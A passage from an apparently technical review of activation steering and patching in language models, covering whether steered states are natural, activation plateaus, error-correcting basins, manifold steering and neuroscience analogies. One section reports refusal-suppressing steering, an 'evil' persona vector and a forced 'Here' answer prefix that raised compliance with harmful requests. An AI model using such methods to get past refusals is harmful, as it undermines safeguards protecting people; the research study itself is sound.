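| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the vector changes the answer to A for both B1 and B2. For B2 it works through U1, which the network also uses for A1, but for B1 it works only through U3, which is inactive in every natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as successes and miss this difference.

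Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered state onto the region between the natural A states. The effect for B1 then disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused it. The check is weaker than it looks, because the projection also removes the effect for B2, which never involved U3. Both altered states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between A1 and A2, where all three units output zero. A point between two natural states also isn't necessarily natural, and the network may treat it differently from either of them.

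An unnatural state can also change how the model responds to its context. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third answer, C, to the same example. After the intervention on B1, the network answers C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas with the untouched B1 state it does so only above 1.25. Someone who tested only weak signals would miss this difference, so it is worth repeating an intervention on many kinds of prompts, although nobody can try them all.

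Whether a departure from the network's normal states is a problem depends on the claim. U3 is a problem if the claim is that the vector shows how the network normally arrives at A, but not if the goal is only to make the network answer A.

To reduce departures, Grant and colleagues changed how DAS learns its directions. For each patch, they averaged natural states with the values the patched state should have, and they penalised DAS for the patched state's distance from that average. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, directions that caused smaller departures also worked better on classes outside the training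 set.

That transfer is the best argument for the penalty, but the researchers point out that a smaller departure doesn't guarantee that dormant pathways stay inactive. The target is also an average, and the network classifies the average of A1 and A2 as B.

### States that no prompt can produce

We can also judge whether a steered state is natural by asking whether any prompt would produce it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt would.

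Prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they can produce at most countably many states. Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a steered state and the state that some other prompt produces. If the model's activation functions are smooth enough, this distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, and for each case they construct weights that make the distance positive. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two states equal, and ordinary training preserves this. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them produces the steered state is also zero.

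The result covers vectors made from the difference between two averages. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered state match another prompt's state at one position, but the two runs would almost surely differ at the next position.

This is much weaker than it sounds, because the theorem applies to any push, however small. Suppose the natural states were the whole numbers on a line. A random push of about a millionth would move a state at 3 off the whole numbers just as surely as a push of about a half, though it would have almost no effect on later layers. Jazayeri and Afraz's manifold is the region that natural activity occupies, and a state can lie well inside that region without exactly matching any natural state. Someone judging a steering experiment needs to know how close the steered states are to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave open.

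The theorem also assumes exact numbers. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to 1 in this format gives 1, so a small enough push can leave the state unchanged. Mishra and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover such rounding, though a version of Llama with 4-bit weights gave similar experimental results.

Their experiments used three small chat models and two kinds of steering, one that suppresses refusals and one that adds an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They first tried to recover prompts from states with an algorithm that tries every token at the first position until one produces the given state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural states but failed at the first token on steered states. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position,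 they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

The failure at the first token is not very surprising, because the search there covers only one natural state per vocabulary entry, and a longer prompt could produce many others. A natural state matches perfectly only because its own prompt is among the candidates. A fairer test would compare the steered state's distance from its nearest natural state with a natural state's distance from the nearest state produced by a different prompt.

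Mishra and colleagues also placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model began to comply, but its states moved further from the steered ones. Automatic prompt optimisation and instructions to copy the steered answer didn't reproduce the steered states either. These attempts cover a tiny share of possible prompts, but they show that similar behaviour can come from different states.

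When the researchers used a cruder attack, forcing answers to begin with "Here", Llama 3 8B complied with 93% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Steering achieved 99%. Successful steering doesn't show that a prompt could put the model in the same state, but users may be able to get the same behaviour even if no prompt produces that state.

### Measuring how natural a state is

The simplest measures compare the length and direction of states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers steered, patched and added noise to states in Gemma 3. The altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For the middle 90% of pairs of natural states, the cosine ranged from 0.997 to 1.000 and the length ratio from 0.90 to 1.11. The altered lengths are within the natural range, but a cosine between 0.99 and 0.997 would be below it.

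A comparison with the next position in the prompt is better evidence. The interventions shifted states about as much there but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

Length and angle don't account for natural states varying much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring displacement in each direction in units of the natural standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a push of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction and ten standard deviations in the second. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) accepts a state if its distance is below the 95th percentile of natural distances. But the method first discards the directions in which natural states vary least, so it can miss a push in those directions.

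Mahalanobis distance also assumes that natural states form a single cloud that is densest in the middle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that the states for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B lie around a loop. If an experimenter fits one cloud to all seven days, the empty centre of the loop gets a distance of zero and looks like the most natural state.

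Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model from one day of the week to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the natural states. Probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated words became more likely than any relevant answer in some tasks. Distances along the curve also matched the distances between the model's natural output distributions better than straight-line distances did. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 for the curve and 0.89 for the straight line, and for ages it was 0.999 for the curve and 0.36 for the straight line.

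*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with states that represent normal distributions. Straight-line steering from a mean of 300 towards 700 gave a distribution that was too wide when the mean reached 500. In both studies the outputs showed that the injected state was not one the network normally produces, but a dormant pathway can produce ordinary outputs.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on a billion states, so they didn't have to choose a shape for the natural region in advance. To repair a steered state, they mix it with noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise, which brings the state back towards the natural region. This made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. But the diffusion model processes each position separately, so it can't detect that a Louvre state is out of place in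 the middle of a Colosseum prompt. The repair also changes the injected state, so any effect comes from the repaired version.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that outputs become less reliable as steering pushes states further from the manifold. Even if so, distance may not reveal whether a successful intervention used the model's ordinary mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting dormant pathways, which were inactive on every test prompt, in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They could switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The planted pathways provide known answers against which to check a measure such as distance, though they can't settle how often such pathways occur in practice, which earlier researchers had disputed.

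Liu and Chen measured how natural an injected state is by its distance to the nearest natural state and by its distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. A useful distance should be larger for successes that needed the planted pathway than for genuine ones. On prompts that called for "he" or "she", this was true of both distances in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, worse than guessing. Neither exceeded 62% on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking push change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance did well in some cases and badly in others.

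A test applied further along in the network worked better. It limits each later MLP neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their ranges, the test ranked successes correctly in 82% to 100% of comparisons. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, as in the three-neuron problem, this fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models.

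In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with whole-state patches, mean-difference patching or ordinary DAS relied heavily on neurons outside their ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, where 49 of 154 DAS successes relied on such neurons after the researchers barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the state's main direction of variation. The same check caught 80% to 94% of successes that used planted pathways with out-of-range neurons, so the low figures suggest that ordinary interventions rarely use pathways of that kind. But it caught at most 2.6% of successes when the planted pathways used an unnatural combination of ordinary values, so the models could contain many pathways of this second kind that the check would miss.

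## Watching what later layers do to a disturbed state

An injected state passes through all the remaining layers before it affects the output, and those layers can change it considerably. They may turn an unnatural state back into one the model also produces on its own. If the expected behaviour then appears, the experimenter has better reason to think the model produced it in its usual way. But the layers may also cancel the injected change, in which case the behaviour won't appear even if the model does use the representation.

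### Activation plateaus

As a disturbance to a natural state grows, its effect on later layers stays close to zero up to a point and then rises steeply. Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel described plateaus in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and others have since found them in much larger models.

To measure a plateau, experimenters usually rotate the state instead of adding a vector to it, so that its length stays the same. If *a* is the state and *d* is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, a rotation by the angle α gives

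cos(α) *a* + sin(α) |*a*| *d*

An experimenter can disturb a model's internal state by rotating it, which changes its direction but not its length. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 30 degrees towards (0, 1) gives about (8.7, 5), which also has length 10. The experimenter puts the rotated state back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and measures how far the state at a late layer has moved from its undisturbed value. Plateaus, which are ranges of rotation over which the late state barely moves, are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement.

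In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated states at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the response at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that pushes the response over a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the weaker direction could produce alone.

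Some experiments test whether a model is more sensitive to directions that stand for concepts than to mixtures of those directions. Many researchers believe that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions must overlap, and each active concept slightly activates others. A model that computes with these directions has to suppress this interference without suppressing the concepts themselves, which is a form of error correction.

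Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of a push along two directions, each in units of the push that breaks the plateau alone. (The size of a push here is the sine of the angle.) Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a mixture breaks the plateau roughly when

*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ = 1

If *p* is 2, only the overall size matters, and an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as a push along one direction. If *p* is above 2, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/*p*). They compared six kinds of direction:

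| Direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean *p* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference between average states on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | The most active directions in the autoencoder's dictionary | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | A search for the pushes that change later states most | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
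| Random difference | Average difference between states on unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Principal component | Directions in which natural states vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random | Drawn at random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The contrastive result held in five other models. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, *p* fell steadily to 2. The random differences are the best control because they are made the same way as the contrastive directions, except that the paired texts share no concept.

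The model therefore seems to treat some meaningful directions differently, but the effect is small. At the median *p* of 2.3 for contrastive directions, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect. The true *p* may be higher, because contrastive directions probably only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

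A high exponent *p* doesn't establish that a steering vector is a feature either. In preliminary experiments, searching for the highest *p* produced directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may not come from error correction. Training may simply have made the model robust, or later layers may pull any small departure back towards the natural region, regardless of its direction.

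Whatever causes them, plateaus make weak steering hard to interpret. If a small push has no effect, the state may still be on its plateau. A random control vector may also leave the state on its plateau when a steering vector of the same size moves it off. This shows that the two directions differ, but not that the steering vector represents the concept it's named after.

### Layers that undo the previous layer's work

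Some of this absorption happens within a single layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring additions partly oppose each other, with a typical cosine between −0.3 and −0.15. When the researchers rescaled one layer's addition to between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer opposed larger additions more strongly.

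The next layer shrinks a small push in some directions and amplifies it in others. In certain directions, it adds roughly λ*v* to a small push *v*, where λ depends on the direction. Among the fifty directions in which the previous layer's addition was strongest, λ tended to be near −1 or near 0.5. A push of 4 therefore shrinks to about 0 where λ is near −1 and grows to about 6 where λ is near 0.5. Two steering vectors that start at equal length can thus differ greatly in length one layer later.

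Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the wrong ones. They didn't test this idea, but in ordinary runs later layers do remove content that the model itself wrote, so the fact that they remove a push doesn't show that the push was unnatural.

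The reversal can't fully explain plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus but doesn't show the reversal. It may help explain why steering sometimes has to be very strong. The correction starts to weaken once a layer's addition is more than twice its normal size, and Patrawala and colleagues note that effective steering has needed up to ten times a feature's highest observed value. If they are right, the model cancels much of a moderate intervention, and one large enough to survive is far outside the natural range.

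*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed injected vectors over many layers. The disturbance shrank exponentially along the injected direction, and the cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1. The rising cosine is weak evidence that later layers corrected the disturbance. Suppose an injection turns (10, 0) into (10, 5), which gives a cosine of 0.89. If later layers add (30, 0) in both runs, the states become (40, 0) and (40, 5), and the cosine rises to 0.99 even though the injected 5 is still there. The shrinking component does show removal, but only along the injected direction. An attention head may already have copied the information to another position, or an MLP may have used it to write to a different direction.

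### Basins around natural states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, study whole regions of states with a circular probe. They start from a state *x*, choose a direction at right angles to it, and trace the circle of states that have the same length as *x* and lie in the plane containing both. They pass each point on the circle through one or more layers and measure growth, which is the length of the output state divided by the length of the input state, and speed, which is how far the output moves for each small step round the circle. They call a region of low speed, where the layers squeeze neighbouring states together, a basin.

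They compared natural states with several kinds of synthetic state. They made "shuffled" states by randomly exchanging each entry among natural states, which preserves every entry's average and spread. They drew "Gaussian" states from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations between entries as the natural states. Gaussian states would mostly pass a test based on Mahalanobis distance, because that distance uses only those averages and correlations.

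The layers nevertheless affected natural and synthetic states differently. Natural states usually grew a little and often lay at a small local peak of growth, while synthetic states shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each model, growth alone ranked a natural and a Gaussian state correctly 96.5% of the time in Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% in OLMo 3 7B. At the last layer tested in Qwen, however, the measure was no better than guessing.

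On a circle through two natural states, a stretch of high speed separated the two, so each lay in its own basin, whereas two synthetic states generally shared a basin. The height of this high-speed barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs in 94% to almost 100% of comparisons.

Finlayson and colleagues injected synthetic states into a model and followed them through its layers. The states' growth gradually approached that of natural states, and the researchers take this as evidence that later layers move synthetic states into the region that natural states occupy. But growth is a single number, and a state could grow at the normal rate without representing anything that ordinary text would produce.

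The researchers looked for basins along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its states lay in one basin, and many had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. Its states lay in the refusal basin when it refused to explain how to poison someone. The researchers then asked the harmless question again and moved only the first state of the answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and most of its later, unsteered states also lay in the refusal basin.

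Continued refusal after one push doesn't show that the push moved the model into its natural state of refusing, because the refusing words already written make further refusal likely, and later positions can also draw on the steered state through attention. Copying the steered run's first words into an unsteered run would show how much of the later refusal comes from the words alone. The demonstration also used only one harmless and one harmful request.

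The language experiment is better evidence that basins matter, because Finlayson and colleagues used them to predict the right dose. They built a steering vector at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B from the average states on English and Chinese Wikipedia. States from each language lay in their own basin. For each English state, the researchers found the lowest speed in the neighbouring basin and set the steering strength to land there. They compared this with the unscaled vector, with the best fixed strength, and with the best strength they could find for each state separately. On 10,000 tokens of web text from outside Wikipedia, the model's most likely next token was as follows:

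| Steering strength | Chinese | Another language's script |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled vector | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each state | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Setting the steering strength by the basin produced 4% more Chinese tokens and 19% fewer tokens in another script than the best fixed strength did. Part of this gain may be because the researchers tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, since on Wikipedia text the share in another script fell only from 11.2% to 10.6%. Still, the basins could be used to predict a useful strength for each state without any tuning. They don't show that a steered state in the Chinese basin contains the same information as a state produced by Chinese text.

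### Following the natural states instead of cutting across them

A push can also avoid the need for correction by staying close to natural states throughout. Wurgaft and colleagues call this manifold steering. In their main experiments, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the states for each answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, the model also gives some probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the natural outputs for weekdays also form a loop.

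Straight steering skips days that the curve passes through, and it also gives less natural outputs than manifold steering. At 50 points along each path, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance from the model's output probabilities to the curve of natural outputs. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. For weekdays, the total along the path was 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for straight steering. For ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. Over all four tasks, manifold steering kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones.

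They also worked backwards, searching for states that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The states they found lay closer to the curve of natural states than a straight line did. The measure of fit (R²) was 0.77 for the search and 0.42 for the straight line on weekdays, and 0.47 and 0.24 on ages. The search was confined to the 32 dimensions in which natural states vary most, so it had little chance of finding a dormant pathway elsewhere.

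Manifold steering also worked for structures the model learned from the prompt alone. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and prompted the model with a long random walk over the grid. Manifold steering could move the model's predictions along a row or a column while barely changing the other coordinate. In a separate network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, steering in a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination, whereas manifold steering moved the car smoothly up the hill.

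These results suggest that later layers don't repair every unnatural state. But layer 28 is close to the end of this 32-layer model, so few layers remained to make repairs. The same straight push at layer 5 might do less damage, or none. Basins would also produce roughly these jumps between days, if a straight line leaves one day's basin and enters another without passing through those in between.

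Staying on the curve rules out one kind of unnatural state, but it doesn't establish how the model uses the curve. In these tasks the steered concept is itself the answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed outputs directly rather than the intermediate quantities of a longer calculation. Near the end of the model, the curve may simply represent the answer the model is about to output. They also leave open whether concepts such as refusal or flattery have a comparable shape.

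### Brains that return to familiar activity

Neuroscientists have observed the absorbing kind of correction directly. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation* (preprint, December 2022), O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex of two monkeys with light while the monkeys reached for targets. The light changed the neural activity by more than the largest distance between any two states during normal reaches. Yet the change disappeared quickly once the light went off, and the reaches looked the same, except that they started slightly later when the light coincided with the signal to go.

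In two other monkeys, electric current in the same areas sometimes visibly deflected the hand, mostly when the researchers stimulated the primary motor cortex during a reach. The more the current distorted the task-related activity, the more it affected behaviour. Someone who had used only light might have concluded that this activity doesn't matter for reaching.

O'Shea and colleagues explain the difference with a model network in which only a few dimensions control how activity develops during a reach. These made up one in a hundred of the network's dimensions, so a random push of length 1 has an expected length of only √(1/100), or a tenth, within them, and the rest of the push dies away. This is harder to notice because the light did strongly change activity in the dimensions that vary most during natural reaches, which are not quite the ones that control the reach. Someone who chooses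 a steering direction because natural states vary a lot along it could confuse the two kinds of dimension in the same way.

Experiments on memory give more support to the hopeful view of correction. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) trained mice to avoid the part of an arena where they received shocks. They tagged neurons that were active during this training with a light-sensitive protein, and two weeks later used light to stimulate those neurons in a similar arena where the mice had never received a shock. The seven mice with neurons tagged during the shock training avoided the corresponding area. Six mice with neurons tagged in the harmless arena did not, and neither did four mice without the light-sensitive protein.

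The stimulation was crude, with regular flashes four or ten times a second, but the hippocampus largely kept its own firing patterns. While mice ran for food, 22% of tagged neurons and 19% of untagged ones fired more during stimulation. Neurons that fire at particular places kept firing at the same places, and pairs of neurons that usually fired together mostly continued to. Jou and colleagues conclude that stimulation triggered the network's own stored patterns, and that these brought back the memory.

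This would be an artificial disturbance becoming a natural state with the right content, but the link between the two results is indirect. The recordings come from mice that were running for food or had their heads held still, so they don't show the activity that accompanied the avoidance. The firing of pairs before and during stimulation also correlated at only 0.48, so it could have changed a lot. And the researchers excluded the first minute of stimulation to study the steady response, although something in that minute could have triggered the avoidance.

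Disturbed activity can also return to the natural region with the wrong content. In *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026) used recordings of sleeping mice to find the patterns that the visual cortex tends to produce by itself. They then recorded the mice's running speeds and replayed them as pulses of light to other cortical areas while the mice were still. The evoked activity in the visual cortex was concentrated in the cortex's usual patterns and overlapped with the activity during real running. But decoders trained on the evoked activity couldn't predict real running speed, so the network hadn't turned the artificial input into its natural signal for running.

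### Telling a corrected push from an absorbed one

A single toy model can produce all these outcomes. Suppose later layers move every state to the nearest of three natural ones: (0, 0) for neutral text, (1, 0) for affectionate text and (0, 1) for religious text. An experimenter builds a "love" vector from prompts that often mention God and gets (0.6, 0.7).

| Change to the neutral state | Disturbed state | After correction | Resulting text |
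|---|---|---|---|
| Half the vector | (0.3, 0.35) | (0, 0) | Neutral |
| The whole vector | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 1) | Religious |
| Patch from an affectionate run | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Affectionate |

With half the vector, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent affection here. The whole vector leads to a natural state, but not the intended one. A careless reader could still count the religious text as a success if it mentioned God's love.

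Even if later layers correct a disturbed state to the right one, this doesn't establish that the model normally uses the injected representation, because the correction may come after the injection has already produced the answer abnormally. Suppose someone injects a vector at layer 10, and a unit at layer 11 that is silent on all ordinary text activates and writes the expected answer into the residual stream. Layers 12 to 20 then remove the rest of the vector. The state at layer 20 may look just like a natural one with that answer, even though a normally dormant pathway produced it. To detect this, the neuron-range check that Liu and Chen used would have to cover the layers right after the injection. Even then, it would miss unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

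An experimenter with access to the model can distinguish many of these cases by increasing the stimulation in small steps and recording the state at every later layer. If the behaviour doesn't change and the state returns to its undisturbed value, the stimulation has failed, but the model may still use the representation. A better test is then to patch in the whole state from a run that shows the behaviour, because later layers regularly receive that state and are less likely to remove it. If the behaviour does change, the later states should resemble those from natural runs with the same behaviour more than those from other natural runs. A steered state that ended up among those from the religious texts would fail this comparison, even if it looked natural.

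## Testing whether the model computes with the injected value

Even if a disturbed state looks natural a few layers later, it may only make the expected answer more likely. An experimenter can check this by changing what the model has to do with the injected value. Suppose a model keeps a running total, which stands at 5, and the experimenter edits its internal representation of the total to 3 just before the instruction "add 2". If the model answers 5, the edit may have changed the total, or it may only have made the word "five" more likely. With the instruction "add 4", the model should answer 7 if the edit changed the total, but 5 if it only made "five" more likely.

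| What the edit did | "Add 2" | "Add 4" | "Double it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Changed the total to 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Pushed the output towards "five" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowered whatever the model computed by 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

An edit that lowered every answer by 2 would pass both addition tests and fail only the doubling test. The tests therefore need operations whose correct answers change by different amounts when the value changes.

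### A hidden bit that the model updates

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran such a test on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model they fine-tuned to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. A state consists of two visible bits and one hidden bit, and the model writes one letter for the visible pair and another for the hidden bit. Every move flips one of the visible bits, so the visible pair can be worked out by counting the moves. The hidden bit also depends on their order. Move Q followed by move T leads to the same visible pair as T followed by Q, but to the opposite hidden bit. They used two versions of the rules, Q8 and D8, named after mathematical groups. Making move T twice in a row flips the hidden bit in Q8 and leaves it unchanged in D8.

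They edited the model's state at the letter for the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28. They took the difference between the average states for the two values of the bit, kept the part that lay within 16 chosen dimensions out of 3,584, and added it to the state. They left the letter in the text unchanged. If the model had written the letter for 1, the edit made the state at that letter resemble the state for 0. The next hidden bit then showed whether the model had applied the next move to the original value or the injected one.

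After edits to the 16 chosen dimensions, the next bit matched the edited value on 80% of test items in Q8 and 91% in D8. Similar edits to random dimensions, or to dimensions outside those 16, produced a match on only about 2%. Replacing the whole state with the average for the opposite bit worked no better than editing the 16 dimensions. Editing just one dimension was enough in Q8, and editing two was enough in D8.

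To check that the model was applying the move, the researchers kept the edited state and swapped the upcoming move for one that should lead to the other hidden bit. The prediction changed with the move. The model predicted the bit that the move in the prompt leads to more often than the bit for the alternative move, by 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8, where 0 would mean that the move made no difference. With only two possible bits, these gaps mean that the prediction matched the move in the prompt on about 79% and 84% of items.

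The edited state might also have contained a precomputed answer, because the prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing states. To test this, the researchers copied in a real state from another run, in which the next move led to the opposite bit. The model followed the move in its own prompt on 80% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8, and gave the answer from the other run on the rest.

An edit that merely inverted the model's answer would pass all of these tests, because under both versions of the rules, flipping the current hidden bit flips the next one whatever the move. Inverting the answer would be an odd effect for a small shift at layer 12, but the experiments don't rule it out. Adding a "reset" move that always sets the bit to 0 would. After a reset, a model computing with the edited bit would answer 0, whereas an inverted answer would be 1.

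The result holds in a second model family. In Mistral-7B, which the researchers trained in the same way, the next bit matched the edited value on 93% of items in Q8 and 94% in D8, and the gaps in the two follow-up tests were between 0.84 and 0.89. In models trained only on final answers, without the written states, the match rate stayed around 50%. A probe could still read the current bit perfectly at the edited letter in those models, but this was almost guaranteed because the letter was in the text.

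The researchers also let the Qwen model write its own states and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited letter. The edit then determined the next bit on 66% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8, and the final answer followed the edited value on 72% and 85%, respectively. This lasting effect is less impressive than it sounds because, once the model has written the first changed bit as a letter, it can work out the later states from the text.

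The experiment is good evidence that the model computes with the edited value, but weaker evidence that it depends on that value when nobody intervenes. In Q8, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the letter for the current bit to the position where the model predicts the next one, removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, and a set of four accounted for about 69%. The researchers report that the model's ordinary predictions stayed intact, at about 80% correct in Q8 and 88% in D8, and take this as a sign that the block did no general damage. But if the model can do without the connection in ordinary runs, it presumably has another way to get the hidden bit, perhaps from the list of moves.

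### Function vectors

For most steering vectors, nobody knows how later layers should update the injected value. Shih and colleagues examined one common type, the function vector, which experimenters build from the outputs of a few attention heads to make a model carry out a task. If the task is translating into Spanish, a correct prompt lists ten English words with their translations, then a new English word. A shuffled prompt contains the same words but pairs "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro", so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The experimenter finds the heads whose outputs best restore the right answer when copied into shuffled prompts, and averages those outputs over many correct prompts. Adding this average to the state at the end of a shuffled prompt should make the model translate.

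The researchers first built a function vector for the state-tracking model. It produced the intended next bit on 64% of new Q8 items, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. The success rates alone would not have revealed how much the two vectors differed. The function vector was 2.2 times as long as the direct edit, the cosine between them was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the direct edit's 16 dimensions. Later layers may still have converted the function vector into a change in those dimensions, so the two interventions could work through the same mechanism.

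The main comparison used two word tasks, changing present-tense verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. For 64 new prompts per model, the researchers measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer from the same list. As a reference, they copied the correct prompt's state at the final position, at the chosen layer and every later one. This typically multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 82 in Qwen and 14 in Llama. Copying the last layer's state amounts to copying the correct prompt's output, so this result is useful for judging the size of the other effects but reveals little about the mechanism.

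| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Function vector at the tuned strength | 54% | 82% |
| Correct prompt's state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| This prompt's correct-minus-shuffled difference, as long as the function vector | 61% | −10% |
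| Average of such differences from other prompts, same length | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length | 18% | −32% |

"Natural size" means the distance between the correct and the shuffled prompt's states at that layer and position. The tuned function vectors worked well at 77 times the median distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Copying in the state that the model produces on a correct prompt had almost no effect, so the successful vectors weren't restoring that state.

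The failure of the natural-sized vectors is weaker evidence. If a vector's effect were proportional to its length, a vector 77 times shorter than the one that produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen would produce 0.7%, which is what the researchers measured. The same calculation gives 3.2% for Llama, which is within the margin of error of the measured 1.7%. These figures give no sign that a special mechanism switches on at high strength, but two strengths per model are too few to rule one out.

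Comparing vectors of equal length shows that direction matters, but differently in the two models. In Llama, only the Spanish function vector helped much. In Qwen, a function vector for another task raised the correct past-tense form at least as well as the past-tense vector did, so its effect is unlikely to depend on a representation of the past tense. Adding any of several large vectors may weaken the influence of the misleading examples, so that the model relies more on its own knowledge of verbs, but the experiment doesn't test this. The task, layer and strength also differed between the two experiments, so the difference in results may have little to do with the models themselves.

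### Why the natural state may have failed

The researchers chose one setting per model because steering worked well there, and intervened at a single layer and position. They acknowledge that the natural task state may be elsewhere, spread over many positions, or formed only later in the network. Patching the final position also doesn't change the states of the shuffled examples, which come before it, so attention heads in later layers can still attend to them.

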